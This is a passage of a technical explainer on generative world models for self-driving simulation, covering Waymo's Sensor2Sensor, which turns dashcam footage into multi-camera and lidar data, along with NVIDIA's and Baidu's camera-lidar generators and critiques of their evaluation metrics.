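The first Σ is a sum over splats, cᵢ is the colour of splat i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest splat has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, the nearest supplies 60 per cent of the pixel's colour and the next supplies half of the remaining 40 per cent. The last 20 per cent comes from whatever lies behind them.

To fit a scene, Kerbl and colleagues start from a sparse set of 3D points, which software produces when it works out the camera positions. They repeatedly render the scene from the position of a real photograph, compare the two images and adjust the Gaussians to reduce the difference. At intervals they also add or remove Gaussians. Once the scene matches the photographs, they can render it from positions where no photograph was taken.

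This original version assumes that nothing in the scene moves. For moving scenes, Wang and colleagues use a variant called 4D Gaussian splatting, in which time is the fourth dimension. It handles rigid objects, such as cars, and objects that change shape, such as pedestrians. Each moving object has its own model, made of Gaussians, which combines everything the cameras recorded of it. If the cameras see a van's side at one moment and its rear a few seconds later, the model includes both. Lidar points help to place the Gaussians and keep their geometry accurate. The team also replaced the projection step with ray tracing, which works better with fish-eye lenses.

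### Making the rendered video look like a dashcam's

Dashcams differ in their lenses and mounting positions, and both affect how large and distant things look. A lens with a 5 per cent longer focal length makes a car 40 metres away look as large as it would at 38 metres through the original lens. A model trained on videos from one lens and mounting position would therefore misjudge distances in videos from other setups.

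Wang and colleagues first pick a type of vehicle, such as a saloon or an SUV, and then draw the camera's position and angle from a range typical of that type. For a saloon, the virtual dashcam sits 1.1 to 1.3 metres high and may tilt up or down by up to 10°. They base the lens settings on measurements of real dashcams from makers such as Nexar and VIOFO, and vary them randomly, for example by changing the focal length by up to 5 per cent. Finally, they adjust exposure and brightness.

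Each rendered frame then goes into the training set as an input, and the real camera images and lidar scan from the same instant are the target. Splat renderings have flaws, including blur and stray blobs that hang in the air. If the renderings were the target, the model would learn to reproduce those flaws. Using them as inputs teaches it to produce clean sensor data from an imperfect picture.

Wang and colleagues argue that this also prepares the model for poor dashcam footage. That is plausible up to a point, but the variations they list don't include dashcam flaws such as reflections in the windscreen, raindrops on the glass or the heavy compression of internet video. They mask out watermarks and the car's own bonnet, and they prepare the model for this by hiding random areas of the dashcam image in a fifth of the training examples.

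Splatting renders best near the original camera positions, and this limit matters little here because a virtual dashcam is never far from the cameras on the Waymo car that recorded the scene.

### Eight camera views and a lidar scan from one picture

Sensor2Sensor generates eight camera images and the roof lidar's scan at the same time. It doesn't generate radar data or scans from the car's other lidars. The network runs diffusion on compressed camera images and range images, with a separate branch for each. Both branches are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink their input in stages and then enlarge it again.

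The camera branch is based on CAT3D, an earlier model that generates several views of one scene. Like CAT3D, Sensor2Sensor computes attention over all the pictures together, so a lorry that crosses from the front view into the side view can keep its colour and shape. Three of CAT3D's authors are among the Google DeepMind staff whom Waymo thanks in its announcement of the world model, but this doesn't show that the world model uses CAT3D's technique.

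The network needs information about where each camera points, which Wang and colleagues supply as a **ray map**, a grid that accompanies each image. Each grid position stores the origin o and direction d of a line of sight. Everything that could appear at that position lies on the line o + s · d, where s is the unknown distance. The ray maps use the first camera as the common reference point. Because they describe any lens and mounting in the same form, the design isn't tied to one camera arrangement. Adapting it to another vehicle would still require new training pairs with that vehicle's sensors as the target.

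The model generates eight target views from noise and takes the dashcam image as a ninth view, which is clean from the start. An extra channel marks the ninth view as known. At every denoising step, the eight noisy views use information from it through attention. The training loss excludes the ninth view, so the network isn't trained to reproduce an image it already has.

A simpler design would stack the dashcam image onto each target image as additional channels. That would pair the top-left corner of the dashcam image with the top-left corner of the rear camera's image, although the two show unrelated places. When the dashcam image is a separate ninth view with a ray map, the network can learn which parts of it matter for which parts of the output. Wang and colleagues built both designs, and the ninth view scored better on every measure in their image tests.

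**Cross-sensor attention** connects the cameras to the lidar. At each block of the network, the model turns the camera features into K_C tokens and the lidar features into K_L tokens, where each token is the set of numbers that describes one position. Matching layers in the two branches produce tokens of the same length, so the model can join them into one list and compute attention over all K_C + K_L tokens.

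This design has no built-in rule for which lidar beam corresponds to which pixel, so the network has to learn this from examples. *X-Drive* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also generates camera images and lidar range images in two connected branches, but it calculates where the connections should go.

The difficulty is that the position of a lidar return in a camera image depends on its distance, which the model hasn't generated yet. Suppose a camera sits half a metre to one side of the lidar. Seen from the camera, a surface 5 metres away along a lidar beam is shifted by about 5.7°, but a surface 50 metres away is shifted by only about 0.6°. X-Drive therefore tries many distances r_k along each beam, converts each one to a 3D point p_k and projects it into the image:

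d_k · (u_k, v_k, 1)ᵀ = K (R p_k + t)

In this formula, R and t give the camera's orientation and position, K describes its lens, (u_k, v_k) is the resulting pixel, and d_k is its depth. The pixels for all the distances form a line across the image, called the epipolar line. For each lidar position, the model applies attention only to the image features along that line and learns which of them fit. A corresponding step runs in the other direction, from pixels to lidar.

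Xie and colleagues also measured how closely the two outputs agreed. They used a separate network to estimate depth from the generated images and compared it with the generated lidar points. The average disagreement, in units of inverse depth, was 1.69 for X-Drive and 2.32 for camera and lidar generators that worked independently. In a shorter training run, removing the connections raised the disagreement from 1.67 to 1.95, and replacing attention with a plain average along each line raised it to 2.23.

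Wang and colleagues report nothing comparable. They show examples in which the generated lidar points line up with the generated images, but they don't score the agreement or report results with cross-sensor attention switched off. This is a serious omission for a simulator, whose two outputs have to match. Their design may well align the sensors better than X-Drive's, but their experiments don't show that it does.

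### Training the model on its own output

To produce video, Sensor2Sensor generates one moment at a time. If C_t stands for the eight camera images at time t, L_t for the lidar scan and x_t for the dashcam frame, the model learns the probability

p(C_t, L_t | x_t, C_{t−1}, L_{t−1})

Each set of readings depends on the current dashcam frame and the previous set, except the first, which depends only on its dashcam frame.

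Wang and colleagues trained the model, which has about 250 million parameters, on 128 of Google's AI chips in four steps:

1. They trained it for 80,000 steps to generate single moments from a dashcam frame.
2. They added the previous camera images and lidar scan as inputs and trained for another 40,000 steps. Half the time they withheld these inputs, so that the model could still start a sequence from nothing.
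3. They let the model generate sequences from its own earlier output, and saved the results, including any drift.
4. They trained for a further 20,000 steps with these imperfect frames as the history.

The last two steps adapt DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* for programs that learn to act by copying an expert. After its first mistake, a program trained only on situations the expert encountered may be in one the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake. If the program errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 30 steps, that limit is 9 mistakes, compared with 0.3 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

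In DAgger, the program acts, and an expert then gives the right action for each situation it got into. The program trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game with a track suspended in space. A program that only copied a human's laps kept falling off however many laps it trained on, because the human rarely needed to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

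In the version by Wang and colleagues, the action is the next frame, and recorded sensor data replace the expert. The model receives a flawed history that it generated itself and has to produce the real next frame. They found that one round was enough, with generated sequences of only six frames. They kept the real history in a fifth of cases so that the model would still work well with good input.

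This works partly because the dashcam supplies a new real image at every step. If a generated car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the dashcam frame shows where it should be. The recorded frame also remains the correct output, because it shows the same events as the dashcam frame. A world model that runs freely gets no new real images, and once a generated lorry turns off where the recorded one went straight on, the recording no longer contains a correct next frame. Success with Sensor2Sensor therefore doesn't show that the same training would keep a closed-loop simulation stable.

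### Results on paired recordings

To test the model against known answers, Wang and colleagues gave it video from a real camera on the front-left bumper of a Waymo car. The car's eight surrounding cameras and roof lidar recorded what the model should produce. The test set contains 1,000 three-second sequences, or 50 minutes of driving. All the training inputs were artificial renderings, so the test shows that the model can handle images from a real camera.

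The main score for images is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, without matching individual pictures. A network trained to classify photographs converts each image to a list of features. The score then treats each set of features as a bell-curve distribution and measures the distance between the two:

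FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the means and covariances for the real (r) and generated (g) images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower scores are better, so a generator can score badly because its images look wrong on average or are too much alike.

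The Fréchet video distance, or FVD, applies the same formula to features from a network that recognises actions in short videos. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* to account for the order of frames as well as their appearance. They also found that two sets of real videos from the same source score above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of videos in each set. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test with the same number of samples.

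Wang and colleagues compared Sensor2Sensor with a version of X-Drive adapted to take the dashcam image as an input, and with the simpler design that stacks the dashcam image as channels. They also tested VGGT and π³, two networks that reconstruct a 3D scene from pictures. The table adds two measures that compare each generated image with the real one. PSNR measures pixel accuracy, and higher is better. LPIPS, which is also a training loss in the lidar autoencoder, measures perceptual difference, and lower is better.

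| Method | FID | PSNR | LPIPS | FVD (front view only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 250.93 | 14.73 | 0.491 | 2,373 |
| π³ | 246.27 | 14.93 | 0.458 | 2,007 |
| X-Drive, adapted | 8.30 | 18.61 | 0.345 | no video |
| Sensor2Sensor, dashcam stacked as channels | 6.88 | 18.69 | 0.346 | 293.73 |
| Sensor2Sensor | 6.47 | 19.06 | 0.316 | 278.12 |

VGGT and π³ do so badly because they can only rebuild what the input camera recorded, and leave most of the other views empty. X-Drive is a more informative comparison. Sensor2Sensor's FID is 22 per cent lower, but the two are much closer in pixel accuracy. Their PSNRs of 19.06 and 18.61 correspond to typical errors of about 11 per cent and just under 12 per cent of the full brightness range. A bumper camera records little of what the side and rear cameras do, so much of each result is guesswork. Sensor2Sensor's images look more like real street scenes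 but aren't much closer to what was actually there.

X-Drive was also tested on data it wasn't designed for. Xie and colleagues designed it for nuScenes, a public dataset with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, where its FID was 17.37 (lower is better). The adapted version reached 8.30 in Waymo's test, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the tests use different images.

A lower FID doesn't guarantee better pictures. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that extra denoising steps improved an image generator's scores on a measure of individual image quality but also raised its FID. Two-thirds of the increase arose because the images had drifted towards simpler compositions than those in the reference set. It's useful for a driving simulator to match the overall mix of real street scenes closely, but FID can't show whether a particular traffic light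 is the right colour.

### What the lidar score measures

For lidar, the score is the Chamfer distance, the nearest-point measure that Nguyen and colleagues used on resized scans, here applied to the generated and the real point cloud. *3D Shape Generation* (2025), a survey, gives the usual formula for clouds A and B:

CD(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ min_b ‖a − b‖² + (1/|B|) Σ_b minₐ ‖a − b‖²

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of points. The first term penalises generated points where nothing should be, and the second penalises real surfaces that the model left out. Definitions vary. *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2023) uses plain distances instead of squared ones and measures them in only one direction.

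Sensor2Sensor scored 8.68 and the adapted X-Drive 10.02, a difference of 13 per cent. Both used the same lidar autoencoder, so the difference comes from the generators. Wang and colleagues don't specify which version of the score they used or its units, so 8.68 is hard to interpret on its own. If distances are in metres and the score sums their squares in both directions, the typical distance to the nearest point is about 2 metres. If it sums plain distances, the typical distance is about 4 metres. Either would be far too large an error for a car that has to pass a cyclist, but the average includes buildings and parked cars that the input camera couldn't record, and the score doesn't separate errors on visible objects from reasonable guesses about hidden ones.

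Chamfer distance also changes very little when a small object is missing. If a real scan has 100,000 points, 50 of them on a pedestrian the model left out, and the nearest generated points are a metre away, the omission adds only 0.0005 to the squared score. A model could therefore improve its Chamfer distance by placing distant walls more accurately, even while leaving out pedestrians.

### The cost of adding lidar and the gain from DAgger

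Generating lidar as well made the images slightly worse. A version of Sensor2Sensor that produced only images reached an FID of 6.20, against 6.47 for the full model. PSNR fell from 19.12 to 19.06, and LPIPS rose from 0.307 to 0.316. In the design with stacked channels, FID also rose, from 6.63 to 6.88. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, but the similar rise in both designs suggests that the effect is real, if small.

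The scores show no sign that training on lidar improved the model's images. An improvement would have been just as plausible, because lidar's exact distances might have taught the model useful geometry. The experiments don't show why this didn't happen, but the network may have been too small to handle both images and lidar. A much larger model, like one built on Genie 3, might not face the same trade-off.

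DAgger training lowered the front-view FVD from 288.90 to 278.12 (4 per cent) and FID from 24.65 to 21.54 (13 per cent). These FIDs aren't comparable with the 6.47 for single images from all eight cameras. The gain in FVD is modest, but a large one could hardly have shown up in a three-second test, because errors have little time to build up.

FVD also measures drift poorly. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found that it responds to single frames and short movements but not to faults that develop over a longer period. It was most useful for comparing variants of the same model, which is how Wang and colleagues use it here. Lee and Kim point out that FVD also gives more weight to the look of individual frames than to motion, so a flickering video can still score well. Neither score covers the lidar output, where drift matters most.

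Wang and colleagues acknowledge that drift remains a problem in long sequences, for example those over 30 seconds. Small errors in the lidar geometry can add up until the sensors seem out of calibration. They suggest giving the model several earlier frames instead of one as a possible remedy.

### Real dashcams and internet videos

The bumper camera was an easier source than the videos the feature is meant to handle. It is part of a Waymo car, so the engineers know its lens and position exactly, and it has no windscreen in front of it. For a video from the internet, nobody may have recorded the camera's lens or position. Sensor2Sensor needs both for its ray map, and Wang and colleagues don't explain where they get them for such videos.

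They tried the model on real dashcam recordings, phone videos and internet footage, including crashes and near misses at night. No Waymo sensors recorded those scenes, so there was no real sensor data to compare the results with. Instead, 26 people ranked the output of three models by how realistic it looked and how well it matched the input. The table shows how often they placed each model first.

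| Model | Dashcam: images | Dashcam: lidar | Internet: images | Internet: lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Drive, adapted | 3% | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensor2Sensor, dashcam stacked as channels | 13% | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Sensor2Sensor | 83% | 68% | 85% | 58% |

Raters clearly preferred Sensor2Sensor, overwhelmingly so for images, but they judged few scenes. Wang and colleagues used 40 sets of samples in all, and the exact percentages are consistent with 260 rankings per column, or 26 people judging ten scenes each. Sensor2Sensor's lead was also smallest for lidar generated from internet footage, where a check against real measurements would matter most.

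People can tell a recognisable lorry from noise in a point cloud, but they can't judge by eye whether it is 18 or 20 metres away. The ratings are therefore evidence that the scans look right, but not that the distances are accurate. Waymo could test the distances by placing a shop-bought dashcam behind the windscreen of one of its own cars and comparing the lidar generated from the video with the car's real lidar. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

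Other developers have since started using dashcam footage. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model that turns internet dashcam clips into video from seven cameras, but not lidar data, as extra training material for the company's driving software. The generated views follow the events in the original clip, and users can't edit what happens next.

Sensor2Sensor has the same restriction because its formula contains the dashcam frame x_t where a closed-loop world model has the driving action a_t. The converted drive is therefore open-loop and follows the original driver's path. The converted data can show whether the Driver detects a hazard, but the Driver can't act on what it detects.

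*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by reconstructing the layout and traffic movement of each scene, with real distances and map positions, from dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities. A driving program can then take its own path through the scene. However, in these closed-loop tests the simulator gives the program information about the scene directly, so they don't test how well the program interprets camera and lidar data.

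One clip in Waymo's announcement follows a real event at first, then switches to camera and lidar data that the world model generates as the Driver evades a car going the wrong way. Waymo may be able to start such a simulation with a converted dashcam video and have the world model take over when the Driver leaves the recorded path. Waymo calls its converted videos simulations but hasn't said whether the Driver can change course in them.

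## Adding lidar output to a large pretrained video model

Wang and colleagues designed Sensor2Sensor for eight cameras and a lidar from the start. Genie 3 generates one video from one viewpoint, so Waymo had to give an existing model the rest of a car's sensors. A general video model of this kind lacks:

- **Several calibrated cameras.** A car's cameras have fixed positions and different lenses. A cyclist who leaves one image has to enter the next at the right moment and the right size.
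- **True distances.** A camera with focal length f shows a point at sideways position X and depth Z at pixel position u = f · X / Z. If every length doubles, including the distance the camera moves between frames, u stays the same. A model can therefore generate flawless video without settling on a scale, but a lidar scan has to be in metres.
- **A lidar output.** Video models produce colours, while a lidar scan needs distances, echo strengths and missing returns.
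- **A common clock.** Genie 3 generates up to 24 frames per second. With a lidar that makes 10 sweeps per second, that is 2.4 frames per sweep, and the two line up only every half second, after 12 frames and 5 sweeps.

Waymo hasn't explained how it added any of these. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) explains how NVIDIA did so for its own model, and NVIDIA has released the code and trained weights. The model, Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto, is from November 2026 and generates up to 11 camera views and a 360° lidar scan. NVIDIA built it from Cosmos3-Nano, a general model that generates single-view video, and then turned it into a faster version for live simulation, Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto.

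### How NVIDIA encodes the lidar

NVIDIA stores each sweep as a range image and compresses it with an attention-based autoencoder modelled on Che and colleagues' design. The scanner has 128 beams and 3,600 firing directions. NVIDIA halves the image's columns to 1,800 by keeping the nearer return from each neighbouring pair. Each pixel has channels for range, intensity and validity, but not elongation.

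Lidar returns closer than 5 metres or farther than 100 metres count as missing. The lower limit would be a serious restriction for Waymo, whose short-range lidars measure what is right beside the car.

The autoencoder shrinks each side of the lidar image by a factor of 16, so a sweep becomes an 8 × 113 grid of 904 tokens, each made of 128 numbers. A 720p camera image becomes 920 tokens, so the generator handles grids of similar size from both sensors.

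In training, NVIDIA uses the same kinds of loss as Waymo for range, intensity, validity and the bell-curve penalty. Where Waymo applies LPIPS to surface normals, NVIDIA has two simpler geometric terms. One converts the pixels to 3D points and adds up the errors in metres. The other compares the errors of neighbouring pixels. If e_j is the range error at pixel j, it penalises

ρ(e_j − e_k)

for each neighbouring pair j and k, where ρ grows with the square of small differences and in proportion to large ones. If a whole wall is 3 centimetres too far away, the differences are zero and the wall stays flat. If its pixels alternate between 3 centimetres too far and 3 too near, every difference is 6 centimetres. NVIDIA repeats the comparison on coarser grids, using every second, fourth and eighth pixel, to catch broader waves.

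On 846 test sweeps, the rebuilt scans had a median range error of 3.6 centimetres but a mean of 42 centimetres. Most pixels are therefore accurate, but a minority are off by metres. The large errors are probably at the edges of objects or where the decoder missed a return, which this test also counts as a range error. The public version of the autoencoder by Che and colleagues had a median error of 9.7 centimetres and a mean of 97 centimetres. Part of the difference comes from resolution, because its scans have only 1,024 columns and NVIDIA scored both autoencoders at the original 3,600 columns. The two were almost equal by Chamfer distance, at 16.7 and 17.3 centimetres.

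### Putting the sensors on one clock

NVIDIA's cameras record 30 frames per second, and the video autoencoder merges four frames into one latent, so there is one camera latent every 133 milliseconds. The lidar autoencoder keeps every sweep separate, so there is one lidar latent every 100 milliseconds. The two streams coincide every 0.4 seconds, after three camera latents and four lidar sweeps. If the model matched latents by their position in each sequence, it would pair the camera latent at 1.33 seconds with the lidar latent at 1.0 seconds. NVIDIA therefore marks every token with its physical time.

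The lidar sweeps stay uncorrected for the car's motion, so the model learns the distortion that a spinning scanner produces as the car drives.

Baidu, which operates the Apollo Go driverless taxis, avoids the mismatch in *Apollo World* (2026) by running all its cameras and lidars at 10 readings per second. This is simpler but produces only a third as many camera images per second as NVIDIA's model. Waymo could have used either solution, or changed Genie 3's frame rate.

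### Linking the cameras and the lidar

Seven 720p cameras over 13.2 seconds produce 7 × 100 × 920 = 644,000 tokens, and the lidar adds about 120,000. The model's control inputs, which contain the road layout and the traffic, are the same size and bring the total to 1.53 million. Comparing every token with every other would take more than two trillion comparisons in each attention layer.

*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* describes an arrangement that requires less computation. Attention covers the whole clip within one sensor's stream, but only the preceding 0.4 seconds between sensors. A simplified version, in which cameras exchange information only about the same instant, illustrates the reduction. With 11 cameras and 100 latents each, full attention compares (11 × 100)² = 1.21 million pairs of latents, while the simplified version compares 11 × 100² + 11² × 100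 = 122,100, about a tenth as many.

Dividing attention can distort the result if a camera's own recent images also appear in the group for other sensors. Suppose a patch of the front image has two equally relevant matches, one in its own earlier image and one in the side view. Each should get half the weight, but counting its own view twice would make the split two-thirds to one-third. NVIDIA therefore keeps the groups separate and combines their outputs o_b as

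o = Σ_b (Z_b / Σ_c Z_c) · o_b

where Z_b is the sum of the exponentiated match scores in group b, and c runs over all the groups. This gives exactly the same result as a single attention step over all the permitted tokens.

NVIDIA identifies each camera by adding a learned list of numbers to every token from that camera. This works because its training cars all have the same camera arrangement. *Apollo World* instead gives each token the origin and direction of its line of sight, much like the ray maps in Sensor2Sensor. This suits a company with several vehicle types better, because it includes the geometry that the learned numbers leave out.

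While converting the model for streaming, NVIDIA tested different ways for cameras to use each other's images. It measured the Sampson error, which is how far matching points in two overlapping images are from positions the cameras' geometry allows. When cameras could use each other's images only from the nearest moment, the error for the two front pairs was 10.6. When they could use images from the previous 0.4 seconds, it fell to 5.7. Image quality got slightly worse, with FID rising from 98.7 to 102.6. The test covered only ten scenes.

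In a second test, on 50 scenes, NVIDIA linked only neighbouring or overlapping cameras. FID improved from 61.3 to 56.2, but the Sampson error rose from 5.5 to 6.8 and the model ran no faster, so NVIDIA kept the links between all cameras. Baidu links only sensors whose views overlap, and *HelloWorld* links only adjacent cameras. NVIDIA's result doesn't show that these designs are worse, because Baidu's lines of sight may help the network find matches with fewer links.

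The Sampson error is also an incomplete test of calibration, because NVIDIA fits the camera geometry to the generated images instead of using the cameras' known positions. Views that agreed with each other but matched a slightly different camera arrangement would still score well.

None of these tests covers the link between cameras and lidar. NVIDIA doesn't report results with that link switched off, or a score for how well the generated images match the generated scans. Some of the agreement between images and scans must come from the control inputs, which place the same road in both, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of attention.

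### Why each camera keeps its own caption

Cosmos3-Nano learned from videos that were each paired with their own text description. A single description of everything around a car would not fit this training, because each camera shows something different. An overtaking van can move left in one camera's view, move right in another's, and be absent from a third's. If the front camera's tokens could use a description of the rear view, the model might put a police car in front of the car when it should be behind.

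NVIDIA therefore gives each camera its own caption, and each camera's tokens draw only on that caption. The lidar covers all directions, so its tokens draw on all the captions. An in-house vision-language model, which processes images and text, receives all the views together before it writes the captions, so that every caption gives a van the same colour. A standard introduction lists the cameras in use and their fields of view.

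NVIDIA removes every scene description from a fifth of the training examples. It also removes each camera's description separately with the same probability, so that the model can handle incomplete prompts.

### Training data and order

The training set contains about 988,000 driving recordings, cut into clips of up to 400 frames. With an average of 1.56 clips per recording, the set totals at most 5,700 hours. For comparison, Sensor2Sensor used about 278 hours, and Apollo World used 55,000 scenes of 30 seconds, or about 458 hours.

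These recordings supply the metric scale that general video lacks. Every lidar sweep records distances in metres, and NVIDIA uses each camera's calibrated lens and position to draw the lanes and the boxes around road users into that camera's control video. The model can therefore learn how large a car should appear at a known distance.

NVIDIA first tried to train directly on long clips with many cameras and lidar, but the model learned slowly, particularly the lidar. It had better results with this sequence:

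1. For 60,000 updates, the same network learned single-camera video and lidar as separate tasks. Lidar made up 70 per cent of the examples.
2. For 20,000 updates, it learned to generate several cameras and lidar together in clips of about 2 seconds.
3. For another 20,000 updates, the joint clips lasted up to 13.2 seconds.

In the joint stages, NVIDIA weighted lidar errors twice as heavily as camera errors. It also removed the lidar from a tenth of the examples so that the model could still generate video without lidar. NVIDIA trained the model on 512 of its GB200 processors.

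### What the lidar results show

NVIDIA compared its generated lidar with output from the lidar-only model by Che and colleagues. The layout and feature distances are the same kinds used in the comparison of autoencoders. The scores for change between sweeps are ratios to real lidar, so a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto, 99 sweeps | Che and colleagues, 21 sweeps | Che and colleagues, 116 sweeps |
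|---|---|---|---|
| Layout distance (lower is better) | 4.0 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Feature distance (lower is better) | 12.8 | 33.6 | 44.8 |
| Change between sweeps, whole scan | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Change between sweeps, vehicles | 2.53 | 2.51 | 3.73 |
| Objects that received enough points | 88.5% | 84.3% | 78.8% |
| Object detection score (F1, higher is better) | 0.237 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

The generated scans resemble real ones much more closely overall, but their vehicles are less convincing. The vehicles' shapes change about two and a half times as much between sweeps as they do in real lidar. A driving system that tracks a car over several sweeps could mistake some of that change for movement.

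The detection score is low for both models. It combines the share of real objects that a detector found with the share of its detections that were correct. NVIDIA doesn't report the same detector's score on real scans, so some of the errors may come from the detector itself.

The comparison also can't isolate the benefit of video pre-training, because NVIDIA's system has a different autoencoder, generates camera images alongside the lidar, and uses captions. To measure that benefit, NVIDIA would have to train the same network again from random weights, and it reports no such experiment.

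NVIDIA also didn't train an otherwise identical model without lidar, so we don't know whether adding lidar reduced image quality, as Wang and colleagues found in Sensor2Sensor. The model still generated good images alongside lidar. Without any real starting images, it reached an FID of 45.5 (lower is better), compared with 61.9 for NVIDIA's earlier multi-camera model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5.

A small NVIDIA experiment comes closer to testing whether knowledge expressed in words and images reaches the lidar. NVIDIA kept the road and traffic fixed in one motorway scene and changed only the weather sentence in the captions. It ran ten weather conditions, each with three random starting points. Rain and fog had physically sensible effects on the lidar. In rain, the share of pulses that came back fell from 58.7 to 43.4 per cent, and gaps appeared on the nearby road. Fog removed returns beyond 50 metres.

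A sandstorm reduced the number of returns only slightly, to 54.1 per cent, which is within the variation between the sunny runs. The training recordings presumably include plenty of rain and few sandstorms. The rain result may therefore come from real lidar recorded in the rain rather than from general video.

### Joint, conditional and 3D-based designs

The strongest argument for generating camera and lidar data jointly, as NVIDIA and Baidu do, is that each can influence the other before either is final. If a vehicle looks like a lorry in the unfinished image and a van in the unfinished scan, later denoising steps can resolve the conflict. However, joint generation takes more computation, and training on lidar may make the images worse.

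NVIDIA gives lidar its own autoencoder and new layers that connect it to the generator. *Apollo World* treats lidar more like video. Its three lidar channels replace red, green and blue, and a small mapping layer passes them to a pretrained video encoder, which Baidu leaves unchanged. A decoder fine-tuned on range images turns the generated latents back into distances. In tests on 200 scenes, the model received the first real frame and the scene's layout. Its average Chamfer distance was 27.5 centimetres, and its F1 score for predicting which pulses came back was 0.951 out of 1. Baidu shows vehicles that match across cameras and lidar, but the scores for its sensor generator don't measure that match either.

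A **conditional** design generates the camera video first, then generates lidar data to match it. In *HelloWorld*, a separate branch receives video from seven cameras and produces the matching range images. During training, a frozen decoder converts the branch's latents into distances, so the loss can penalise errors in the geometry as well as in the latents. Developers can add or replace a lidar without changing the camera model, but the lidar branch can't correct errors in the images. If a generated cyclist is the wrong size for the surrounding road, the lidar distance can't fit both the cyclist and the road.

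Tang, Ma and colleagues put the shared scene first. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGen*, combine camera and lidar features in a common **bird's-eye-view** representation, a grid seen from above with height information stored in each cell. A diffusion model generates this grid, and a decoder produces both sensors from it. For each lidar beam, the decoder samples points at distances t_i and calculates a weight w_i for how likely the beam is to stop there. The measured distance is

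D = Σᵢ wᵢ tᵢ

The decoder applies the same procedure to camera rays, but averages visual features instead of distances. A car therefore occupies the same place for every sensor, and engineers can move a camera or change a lidar's beam angles without retraining the generator. The weighted average can still cause depth bleeding, though. If a beam's weight is split between a car and a wall, the resulting distance falls between the two.

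Tang and colleagues also describe LidarDM, which goes further towards conventional 3D simulation. Its diffusion model generates the surfaces of a scene from a map, and software then casts rays into the scene to calculate the lidar scan. Distances follow directly from the surfaces, and simulating a different scanner only requires changing the rays. Echo strength and missing returns are harder to simulate because they depend on materials as well as shape. To produce camera images too, a simulator would have to add colours and textures to the surfaces.

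Building in more geometry makes agreement between sensors depend less on training. But Genie 3 produces only video, so developers would have to train a new generator for a bird's-eye-view grid or a set of surfaces, or reconstruct the scene from finished video. Joint and conditional designs can keep the video generator and add to it, so they are the more natural choice for Waymo. No published test compares all four designs on the same data.

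### How post-training can erase general knowledge

Post-training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce errors on the new data. If the same parameters help to generate both elephants and lamp posts, training on many driving recordings will adjust them for lamp posts, and nothing in the loss penalises the model for getting worse at generating elephants. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It would be easy to miss in an ordinary driving test because the scores could improve while the model lost its knowledge of rarer things.

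One way to protect a model's pretrained knowledge is to freeze parts of it. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* describes a base model with two connected networks, one for processing text and one for generating video. NVIDIA freezes the text network and both autoencoders, but trains the shared layers of the generator. Training could therefore still weaken the model's ability to draw an elephant, even though its understanding of the word is preserved. Baidu also freezes its text encoder, video encoder and camera decoder. It adds small adapters for fisheye cameras and lidar, but trains the shared network along with them.

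*HelloWorld* protects the model at the moment when developers **add new layers**. The layers that link the cameras add their output to the existing signal x:

y = x + W · A(x)

Here A(x) is the information from the other cameras, and W is a matrix that starts at zero. At first y equals x, so the untrained links can't disrupt what the model already does. Training soon changes W and the rest of the network, so this protection is temporary. *HelloWorld* treats whether the model keeps its earlier abilities after full fine-tuning as a separate question for experiments.

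The third measure is to **keep general video in the training data**. HelloWorld starts from NVIDIA's general model Cosmos-Predict2.5, first trains it on a mixture of internet video and single-camera fleet recordings, and adds multi-camera data, maps and 3D boxes later. This addresses the cause of forgetting more directly than the other two measures, at least during the stage that includes general video. NVIDIA's per-camera captions and single-camera first phase may also help because they keep the new task close to the old one, but that phase uses only driving video.

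NVIDIA's tests of its adapted model cover only driving scenes. A direct test of forgetting would compare the original and adapted models' responses to the same prompts for things that driving data lack. Waymo's clips of an elephant and a lion suggest that its model kept some knowledge of such things, though Waymo chose the clips and hasn't reported how often such prompts fail.

### What Waymo's description allows

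Waymo's phrase "into 3D lidar outputs" fits a joint model and a conditional branch equally well. In both, lidar generation can draw on what the video model learned. A bird's-eye-view design is less likely, because Waymo would have had to replace much of Genie 3's output system. The wording also doesn't rule out calculating lidar from Genie 3's finished video, though calling that specialised post-training would be a stretch.

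Other evidence favours a joint model. Waymo's researchers chose that design for Sensor2Sensor, and NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* lists a 2026 Waymo model among joint camera–lidar systems. Neither is conclusive, because Sensor2Sensor is a different model and NVIDIA is an outside observer.

Waymo's claim that most driving simulators learn from scratch on road data is hard to check, because many companies don't publish how their internal simulators work. Among published systems, starting from a general pretrained model was already common. In 2025, Tang and colleagues described fine-tuning existing image generators on driving scenes as the usual approach for camera data. That year, NVIDIA also presented the multi-camera version of Cosmos-Transfer2.5, part of its family of general video models.

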